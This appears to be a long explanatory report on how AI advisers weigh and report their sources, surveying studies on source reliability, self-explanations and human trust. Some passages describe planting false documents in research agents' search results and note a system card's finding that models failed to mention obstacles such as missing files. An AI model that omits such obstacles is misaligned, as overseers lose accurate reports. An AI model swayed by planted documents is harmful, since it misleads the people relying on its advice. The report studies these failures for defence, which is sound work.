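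In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe a source by two probabilities, that it reports a claim if the claim is true and that it reports the claim if the claim is false. For a truth-teller these are 1 and 0. For what they call a randomizer they are equal, so its reports, like those of the uninformative laboratory, should leave everyone's confidence unchanged. Most sources are somewhere in between, and the discounting formula represents a doubted source this way. At r = 0.5, the laboratory's two probabilities are 0.475 and 0.225. Bovens and Hartmann also assume that what one source reports doesn't affect what another reports, which is false of a journalist who copies a story.

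*A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), by the statistician Glenn Shafer, does without q by letting evidence leave part of a person's belief uncommitted. Suppose the laboratory report on its own justified a belief of 0.8 in contamination and left 0.2 uncommitted. An official who gave it a 50% chance of being reliable would halve the 0.8 to 0.4 and leave 0.6 uncommitted, without having to guess what a worthless laboratory would have reported. But the result is a range, here from 0.4 to 1, which may not settle whether the shipment is above the port's threshold.

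A single trust score can also hide what is wrong with a source. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (2012) gives each database separate scores for how much of the truth it includes and how well it keeps out falsehoods. If a port's recall register contained no false entries but missed half of all recalls, an entry would be strong evidence of a recall, but a missing entry would be only weak evidence that there was none. Language models can misjudge what a missing entry shows. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models that checked whether documents were still current caught fewer outdated ones when a record included a true statement that it listed no replacement.

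Doubt about a source also links its reports to each other. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) calculates the exact probabilities when a source's accuracy is uncertain. Suppose the evidence about a newspaper's accuracy amounts to only four reports, three correct and one wrong. Its first story about a shipment multiplies the odds by 3. A second story based on new reporting multiplies them by (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2, because an unreliable newspaper would make both stories unreliable.

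### Telling a language model to distrust a source

An official could also add "the laboratory may be unreliable" to the adviser's prompt and ask again. The model would still read the laboratory report and would have to discount it.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared small language models' answers with the correct arithmetic. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them which answer a predictor had chosen, how often the predictor was right, and that it otherwise picked a wrong option at random. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its choice should not change the odds of any answer. If the predictor is never right, the model should rule out the answer it chose. The table converts the average results into the factor by which the odds of the suggested answer changed.

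| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct factor | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

Qwen was nearly right about the best predictor but didn't discount the bad ones enough. Both models also moved towards answers suggested by "my dog" and by a malicious actor who, according to the prompt, was trying to mislead them. The malicious actor's suggestion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.6, and in some of their written reasoning the models treated it as an instruction to follow. When Guo and colleagues put a professor's suggestion in a web excerpt and warned that the excerpt was untrusted, the factor fell from 39 to 6 in Qwen and from 37 to 8 in Gemma.

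These models have only a few billion parameters, and other models vary widely. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often four models followed a source that gave a wrong answer. Gemma followed the source 1% of the time when the prompt described it as 20% reliable, and 59% of the time when the prompt described it as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 3% to 20%. GPT's barely changed, and Qwen's was about 27% regardless of the stated reliability. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were also particularly likely to accept a false claim when it looked like the official output of a lookup tool. Many advisers receive their documents through such tools.

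*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a made-up document in the style of fan fiction, an anonymous forum or an unsigned manifesto, and asked a factual question that the document answered. It told them to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to say "I don't know" if necessary. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always, although they could rank the same sources correctly when asked. They did much better when a trustworthy document gave a competing answer. A warning therefore seems to work best when the model has something else to rely on, though the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

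People have a similar difficulty. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read about a warehouse fire and learned that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the closet had been empty, but many still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. Giving them another cause reduced the effect. People's estimates can also be influenced by arbitrary numbers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the UN. They answered 25% after the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

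Kapetanovic and colleagues tested language models that grade texts from 0 to 5. When they added a random low score and presented it as an earlier grade, seven of eight models gave lower grades, by up to 0.7 points. In a follow-up test on one model and task, a warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the effect. A warning did help in a separate test where models sorted a company's data into categories. Similar results in people and models don't show that the causes are the same.

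Models also make the opposite mistake of discarding too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open models to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In half the cases, the candidate with priority also had the highest score. Withdrawing the priority in those cases left the right choice unchanged, but the models made it only 47% of the time. In the other half, where withdrawing the priority should have changed the choice, they were right 93% of the time. Letting the models reason briefly raised the 47% to 75%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less.

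An official who tells the adviser to ignore the laboratory could therefore get an answer that still depends on its report, or one that wrongly drops a well-supported recommendation. It is safer to keep the doubt out of the prompt and have a tester run the adviser with the laboratory report and again without it. The two runs give probabilities of 82% and 43%. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that the report came from a real test can then calculate 0.3 × 82% + 0.7 × 43% = 55%, and hold the shipment. This works only if the adviser's two probabilities are sound.

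*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also discounts sources outside the model. It multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability score for that type of source, so dubious documents are less likely to reach the model. But this doesn't control how much weight the model gives to the dubious documents that still reach it.

### Who said it, and what they said

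Without instructions about which sources to trust, models may take little account of how reliable a source is. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news site had given a different number. How far the models moved towards a site's number had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's independently rated reliability, and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better at weighing sites by reliability.

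Part of the problem is that models only partly apply their own ratings of a site's reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site first, their ratings correlated with independent ratings at 0.41, and how far they then changed their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. Asking for a rating first did make the models somewhat more sensitive to reliability.

Models distinguish more consistently between broad types of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or product, each attributed to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. However, repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. At the port, an adviser might at first favor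 the laboratory over an anonymous post, then favor the post once several websites had copied it.

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) argues that whether a model should consider a source's identity at all depends on whether the reader can check the claim directly. If the laboratory publishes its measurements and a calculation, anyone can check the calculation, so it doesn't matter who did it. But the official can't check whether the laboratory really took the measurements, so the laboratory's identity, its record and what it had to lose are all legitimate evidence. An exporter who admits that its own cargo is contaminated deserves more belief than a rival who makes the same accusation, provided that the admission is genuine and harms the exporter's interests.

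Loi objects to models that let a judgment about the source affect their rating of an argument. In one of his experiments, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, and 0.36 when it attributed the same words to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.72 and 0.74. A general preference for one group would have produced the same gap for both arguments. Loi thinks the model marked down an argument that didn't fit the group's expected position, though he notes that the experiment doesn't prove this.

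It may well be reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote the national-security argument, but that doubt concerns the attribution and doesn't weaken the argument. The discounting formula separates the two questions, since r measures trust in the source and the two conditional probabilities measure what its report would show if it were informative. An adviser that gives a single "source quality" score combines them, so the official can't correct one without changing the other.

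### Planted documents

A forger can imitate whatever a model trusts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on research agents. For each of 100 tasks, they wrote documents supporting a false conclusion and put them among the agents' search results. No report adopted the false conclusion without the planted documents, but 54.7% did when there was one, on average across six combinations of software and model. Five documents raised the share only to 58.3%.

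| What Zhu and colleagues varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Institution named as the source: high, medium or low authority | 61%, 58%, 46% |
| Style: research paper, blog, news article or social media post | 61%, 53%, 44%, 38% |
| When the agent received the documents: at the start, during research or just before writing | 41%, 44%, 86% |

The timing made the largest difference. An agent that meets a false document early may find better evidence afterwards, but one that meets it just before writing has already finished its research. Zhu and colleagues planted only documents that five models had all classified as misleading when they checked each one on its own. An agent can therefore adopt a claim that a model would reject in a separate check, though this selection means the result doesn't show how well models detect forgeries in general.

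The effect of style is less certain than the table suggests. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that a relevant false passage lowered a model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, and that the passage's rhetorical style hardly mattered. This may be compatible with the result in the table, because making a document look like a research paper changes the type of source it appears to come from as well as its style.

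In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets so that models couldn't answer from memory. When they placed one false article at the top of an agent's first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several true articles contradicted the false one and the agent could read any number of articles. The agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a planted document did about as much harm near the bottom of the results as at the top, so keeping it out of first place may offer little protection.

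Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the systems, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion. Telling the agent to treat everything as unverified until it found independent support reduced the rate to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. With both defences, the rate was 15% for the best model but 62% for the worst, higher than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same documents as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

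## Can the model itself say what its answer rests on?

Testing 40 sources can take 820 runs of the adviser. The adviser could instead add a sentence to its recommendation, such as "I would still hold the shipment without the laboratory report." This is a prediction about the adviser's behaviour, and a tester can check it by removing the report. If such predictions were usually right, the official could rely on them and skip most of the reruns.

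Many advisers already make a vaguer statement of this kind whenever they cite a source. If an adviser cites the laboratory report for a claim about toxin levels, the official will probably assume that the claim came from that report.

### Citations as reports of influence

The official's assumption is safe only if the citation is faithful, meaning that the document both supports the statement and helped cause it. Some systems write the whole answer first and then look for matching documents, so their citations can be faithful only by luck. Command R+ picks the documents to cite before it writes the answer, which should make its citations more likely to be faithful, but planted phrases could still attract them.

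Besides planting phrases, Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant fact in the cited document. If the citation is faithful, the model should then change its statement or turn to other evidence.

Abbas and colleagues altered dates in the retrieved passages. For a question about the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, they changed a date to 1952, but the model still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages. For a question about the iPhone, they changed the year to 1967, and the model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967. The iPhone answer is absurd, but its citation correctly identifies where the year came from.

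| Model | Claims that came from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models cited much less often than the others, whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. With the larger models, a reader could infer almost nothing about where a claim came from based on whether it had a citation.

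These rates depend heavily on how the test is set up. The first version changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The distance between the true and false years also matters. The 14-billion-parameter model kept the true year in 8.5% of cases when the two were two to five years apart, and in 17.6% when they were more than a century apart. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence, and they consider the version with the smallest changes the fairest.

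Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, perhaps because they remember more. That trend may not hold for today's leading models, which are much larger and newer. In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the false value from the passages and the value it remembered, and warned that the source looked wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. An official would want such a warning from an adviser whose memory conflicts with a document. The swap test needs only the model's answers, so a port could run it on whatever adviser it uses.

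### Memory as a hidden source

Model memory also makes removal tests harder to interpret. If the adviser's memory includes an earlier recall by the same exporter, the adviser may still recommend holding after a tester removes the laboratory report. The report would then seem unimportant.

Abbas and colleagues checked whether leave-one-out scores could at least reveal which claims came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen claim from memory a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. One reason is that several passages may repeat the same fact, so removing one changes little.

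Software that checks whether passages support a claim scored only between 0.45 and 0.55, even though the edited passages contradicted the remembered claims. Better software might do well on this test, but it wouldn't help in ordinary use, because a remembered fact usually agrees with the documents and even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without all the documents. It scored 0.79 on average, which still isn't good enough to act on. No matter how strictly Abbas and colleagues set the warning threshold, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory. The method detects whether a model can recall a value, even when its answer doesn't rely on that memory. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original value without documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages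 for 191 of those.

Trinh and colleagues controlled what went into memory by training three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions and supplied six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents the models had never seen. They adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to label each passage as already known or new. The best method got 52% right, when guessing would get 50%.

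The training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the rankings before and after training scored only 0.34 to 0.56. So even when two advisers read the same documents and give the same answer, a tester may find that different documents mattered for each adviser. One weakness of the labelling test is that its labels record which passages a model saw in training, but a model can still rely on the copy in front of it, as Qwen did with most of the facts it knew.

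A simple precaution is to run the adviser with no documents. Without evidence, the probability of contamination is 20%, so the adviser should recommend release. If it recommends holding in 15 of 20 runs, something other than the documents is causing that recommendation, and the official should know this before interpreting the removal tests. Such a result shows that memory could have taken the place of a missing document, though it doesn't prove that memory drove the advice when the documents were present.

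### Asking what would change the answer

A citation is only weak evidence that a source influenced the advice. A model can go further and give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led it to a different recommendation. A tester can then make that change, ask again and see whether the answer changes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) ran this kind of check in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and found that the results depended strongly on the model and the task. They concluded that people can't trust such explanations in general.

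But to be useful, the explanation has to give the smallest change that would flip the advice. Suppose the laboratory found 40 micrograms of toxin per kilogram, and the adviser would switch to "release" at 22. If it writes "I would release the shipment if there were no toxin", that is true, but the official doesn't learn how far the level would have to fall. "I would release it at 38" is more specific but wrong. To write "I would release it at 22", the adviser has to identify its own decision boundary, the line between the inputs that lead to one answer and those that lead to the other.

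*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could give counterfactuals that were both valid (the answer really changed) and minimal (no smaller change would have changed it). By default, the models made changes so large that the new answer was obvious. When they kept the change small, it often failed to alter the answer. They didn't spontaneously try to predict their own response to the edited case, and telling them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

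Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, seem to reach a more hopeful result. They asked ten models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their answer, and classify the edited version. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive, and the other was whether one sentence followed from another. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over three ways of prompting.

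| Task and model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% (1 billion parameters) | 89.3% (70 billion) |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5 | 12.4% (1.5 billion) | 87.3% (72 billion) |
| Sentence pairs, Llama 3 | 19.8% (1 billion) | 88.5% (70 billion) |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen2.5 | 51.4% (1.5 billion) | 93.6% (72 billion) |

Each doubling in model size came with a rise of about 12 percentage points. But almost anyone could turn a negative review into a positive one by changing "dull" to "engaging", without knowing anything about the model that will read it. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text the models kept, but didn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their result therefore shows that large models can write valid counterfactuals, which is the easier half of the problem in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

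They also found that an explanation can look better while becoming less accurate. In one version of the test, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then edited only those. The edits were usually smaller and closer to what people had marked as important. But in the three largest Qwen models, these edits changed the answer less often on both tasks. For the largest, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%.

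### Stated reasons

Models also justify a choice by naming something the alternative lacks. An adviser might write that it gave little weight to the exporter's safety certificate because the certificate has no date. The official can check whether the date is missing, and a tester can add one to see whether the advice changes.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions by choosing between short profiles, mostly of people and films, and then said which option they had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, said it had ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added to the profile that the director had died in 2010, the model chose that film.

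Most cases were less clear. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi compared the effect of adding it with the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In 25 of about 380 cases from three of the models, the model switched to the rejected option only when the missing fact was added. In 7, it switched only when the irrelevant sentence was added. That is a real difference, but in more than 90% of cases it didn't matter which sentence Rastogi added. A repeat with three other models found a smaller gap that could easily be chance.

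The clearest result came from a version with six options, in which Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one of them. The model was much more likely to switch to that option if it had rejected the option by name (36 cases) than if it hadn't mentioned it (9 cases). The rejected option is often the runner-up, so a small change may be enough to put it ahead. A tester who adds a date to the certificate and sees the advice change should therefore also try adding something irrelevant.

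Rastogi also found that models named a missing fact in 21% of cases without prompting and in 73% when asked for one. Their accuracy was 68% either way. Requiring an adviser to fill in a box marked "what would change this advice" may therefore produce more reasons without improving accuracy.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models can't describe their own behaviour well, developers might train them to. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used removal tests to create the training examples:

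1. Give the model a text and record its answer.
2. Blank out each word in turn, and measure how much less probable the answer becomes.
3. Take the word with the largest effect.
4. Train the model to name that word when asked what mattered most.

They made similar examples for two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model itself blanks out the most important word, and in the other it changes a single word so that its answer will change. They trained two models on about 50,000 examples for each combination of explanation and task. The table shows how often explanations from the larger model, Tulu 2 13B, passed the test of changing its answer.

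| Explanation | Sentiment of short posts | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank out the most important word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change one word to change the answer | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, 15 of the 18 scores improved. Training on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, mostly didn't help.

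A score of 25.5% is close to the best that a one-word answer could achieve, because in a sample of 1,000 posts, blanking out the most influential word changed the model's answer only 30.4% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so if removing that word didn't change the answer, removing any other single word wouldn't have either. For most posts, no single word was decisive, but the test didn't allow the model to say so. An adviser that must always name a decisive source would have the same problem when no single source is decisive.

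The training only partly carried over to new situations. Models that had learned to name important words also got better at the other two kinds of explanation, and somewhat better at naming words in tasks they hadn't trained on. Training on the other two kinds didn't reliably help with new tasks. A developer could try the same approach with whole documents by running leave-one-out on many past cases and training the adviser to predict the results. Judging by these experiments, those past cases would need to resemble the ones the adviser will handle.

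### A case for self-explanations

The most favourable evidence comes from a different test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were much closer to the leading systems of the time than those in the other experiments.

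In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then sees a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and guesses what the first model will say. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

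If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have access to some information about themselves that other models lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the case, whichever model wrote it.

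Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on such moral dilemmas, with a gain of 6%, and most on diabetes diagnosis, with a gain of 43%.

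Mayne led both this study and *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, and their results are compatible. To write a minimal counterfactual, a model has to find the decision boundary, while a predictor only has to guess which side of it a given case falls on. A rough idea of what matters will improve those guesses.

Knowing roughly what matters to an adviser isn't enough to know which source is decisive. Suppose the port's adviser counts the two news reports as independent and writes, "The laboratory report was my main reason for holding the shipment." This is true, since removing that report lowers the probability from 93% to 69%, a larger drop than removing any other source would cause. The statement would help an official guess how the adviser will treat other shipments. But the official would be wrong to conclude that the adviser would release this shipment without the laboratory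 report, because 69% is still above the threshold.

These experiments on self-explanation changed words, facts or features of a case. None asked a model to predict how its answer would change if a whole document were removed. That effect might be easier to predict, because removing a document is a large and clearly defined change, or harder, because the model has to work out how it would have interpreted everything else if that document had been missing.

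### What a model leaves out

An adviser can also mislead by not mentioning a source it couldn't read. Suppose the file with the laboratory report won't open, and the adviser bases its recommendation on the news reports without saying so. The official will assume the advice takes the laboratory's result into account.

Current models do make this kind of omission. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. So it is worth telling an adviser to list whatever it couldn't open, and comparing that list with the system's log of opened files, which doesn't depend on the model's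 honesty.

### When a self-report can replace a rerun

Before an official relies on a self-report, the adviser has to state something that a rerun could prove wrong. It could write "Without the laboratory report I would recommend release", but "I relied mainly on the laboratory report" is too vague to test. The adviser must also be free to write that no single source is decisive.

How the tester asks for the prediction also matters. It seems safer to get the recommendation first, because *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking for explanations can make a model's answers worse. Kalyvas and colleagues got their best results most often when the model explained itself in the same conversation as its original answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* also warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, because a model's explanations can vary between runs, as its answers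 do. If an adviser calls the laboratory report decisive in 11 of 20 runs, the official shouldn't see only one of them.

A tester then has to compare the predictions with what happened when sources were actually removed in past cases. The tester should take the sources that turned out to be decisive and count how many the adviser missed. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure because, if 5 in 100 sources are decisive, an adviser that always writes "this source is not decisive" will be right 95% of the time and will never warn anyone.

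This takes many cases. Suppose the tester finds 60 decisive sources and the adviser correctly identifies all of them. An adviser that misses one in 20 would still have a 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6% chance of a perfect score, so the result only suggests that the true miss rate is below about 5%. If 5 in 100 sources are decisive, the tester has to remove about 1,200 sources to find 60. A port with 40 sources per shipment would need 30 shipments and 24,600 runs. The results apply only to that model and that kind of case, so a new version of the model needs a new comparison.

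After that, the port can use self-reports to decide which reruns are worth doing. If the adviser names two sources as decisive, a tester can check them with 60 runs instead of 820: 20 without each source and 20 with everything in place. That saves 760 runs per shipment, so after about 33 shipments the port would have saved as many runs as the comparison used. The 60 runs will reveal a source that the adviser wrongly called decisive, but not a decisive source that it failed to name, so the port should still run the full test for an unusually serious decision.

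## Do people decide better when they can see what each source contributed?

An official who learns what the advice depends on might catch more of the adviser's mistakes, or might just feel surer of the advice. Several experiments are relevant, but none gave people a full source-sensitivity report. (Experiments on counterfactual explanations use wording closer to such a report's, but they change facts about a case instead of removing sources.) In the most similar experiment, people saw what an AI adviser had concluded from each of two sources separately.

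### Two assessments of the same car

Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had some experience buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each person saw 16 listings from a German website, with photos and specifications such as mileage and year of registration, along with a recommendation from an AI adviser for each listing. Three car experts had determined the right answer for every listing.

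The adviser, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times: from the photos, from the specifications, and from both together. Its input included the asking price each time. All participants saw the overall recommendation, and half also saw the separate assessments based on the photos and on the specifications. Some people in each half also got short written explanations.

With only two sources, this display comes close to leave-one-out, because the assessment from each source is roughly what the adviser would recommend without the other. Suppose the price looks reasonable from the photos but too high from the specifications, and the overall recommendation is "too high". Removing the specifications would reverse the recommendation, so they are decisive. Participants had enough information to work this out, but it wasn't stated on the screen.

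Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the adviser was right on 75% of them, both when the two assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not predict whether the advice was right.

| Listings | Correct adherence, assessments hidden | Correct adherence, assessments shown | Corrective override, assessments hidden | Corrective override, assessments shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
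| All | 69.8% | 74.7% | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who saw the separate assessments followed the adviser more often, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't see them followed 69.8% of the right recommendations and 58.1% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points among people who saw the assessments, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

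Overall accuracy still rose by about 2 points, to 65%, because the adviser was usually right. That rise could be chance, since the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 3.7 points or more. The best group, which had both the separate assessments and the explanations, was right 66.9% of the time. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%.

For every 100 cars, showing people the assessments led them to accept 3.7 more correct recommendations but catch 1.5 fewer of the adviser's errors. This does more harm than good if missing an error is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct recommendation. Showing the assessments would also make people less accurate if they reacted in the same way to an adviser that was right less than 55% of the time.

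The written explanations had a similar but milder effect. They raised correct adherence from 69.9% to 74.6%, while corrective override fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that the explanations helped people spot errors, because they may instead have made people follow all advice a little more.

When the assessments of a car agreed, people who saw them took the agreement as confirmation and caught only 25% of the adviser's errors, down from 37.5%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The error figures come from only eight wrongly assessed cars of each kind, so they are imprecise.

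### If agreement carried information

Mishra and colleagues designed their experiment so that agreement between two assessments didn't predict whether they were right. In practice, assessments that agree are often more likely to be right, so it makes sense to trust them more. The experiment can't show how people would behave if disagreement did predict errors, especially if they learned this from experience. Participants never found out which of their decisions were right.

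But they also didn't know that agreement was useless, so they would probably have reacted in much the same way, at least at first, if agreement had been a sign that the adviser was right. Suppose the assessments agree on half of 100 cars, and the adviser is right about 90% of those and 60% of the others, which still makes it right 75% of the time overall. If people followed and rejected its advice at the rates in the table, showing the assessments would raise their accuracy by 3.8 points instead of 2.2. But they would catch no more of the adviser's 25 mistakes with the display (10.6) than without it (11.1). So the objection makes the display look better on accuracy, but the display still wouldn't help people find mistakes unless they started reacting to disagreement.

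How much agreement should count also depends on whether the assessments are independent. Both came from the same model and used the same asking price, so a mistake about what such cars cost could have affected both. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which people treated repeated information as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count.

It is less clear why people ignored disagreement. Nobody had told them what disagreement meant for the adviser's reliability. The assessments from photos also tended to be that prices were reasonable, so participants may not have taken a conflict with them seriously. Some people may not have looked, and the experiment didn't record whether they did.

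Mishra and colleagues suggest three changes to the design, none of which they tested:

- Show the separate assessments only when they disagree, so that agreement can't persuade anyone. This seems too weak by itself, because people who saw disagreement didn't act on it. Regular users would also learn that an empty screen means agreement.
- State what disagreement means for the adviser's reliability, for instance that it is right only 60% of the time in such cases. A developer could do this only after checking past cases, and only if disagreement does predict errors.
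- Explain the conflict itself. In the experiment, each explanation argued for its own assessment, and the explanation of the overall recommendation could not mention any conflict. A buyer might learn more from a sentence such as "The car looks well kept, but the mileage is too high for this price."

### Contributions without a recommendation

Mishra and colleagues think the display may have failed because it described how the adviser reached its view but added no evidence about the car. Participants could already see the photos, and learning how the adviser interpreted them gave participants no independent way to check whether the adviser was right.

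An older experiment had the same weakness. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which a system gives evidence for and against each option but doesn't recommend one. The hope was that people would think harder without a recommendation to rely on. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this part of the proposal on 375 people in Germany.

For each of four people, participants read 20 facts, such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The evidence came from a simple statistical model and showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the model's estimate. Kornowicz calculated these contributions with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

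Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
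| Evidence on request, no recommendation | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance, but people did spend more time on the evidence. Of the 91 people who had to request the evidence, 57 opened both sides every time.

This is weak evidence against Miller's idea. The model itself scored only 0.178, and people without help did almost as well, so they had little to learn from it. Kornowicz describes an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues that had the opposite result. Seeing evidence for and against each option improved people's estimates of house prices without slowing them down. That task involved six facts about each house instead of 20, and participants saw some of the evidence without asking for it.

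Still, a chart of contributions gives people little they can check. A bar can show that a university degree raised the estimate by a certain amount, but not whether the degree should have had that effect. A table of each source's contribution to the advice about a shipment would have the same limitation.

### Evidence that people can check

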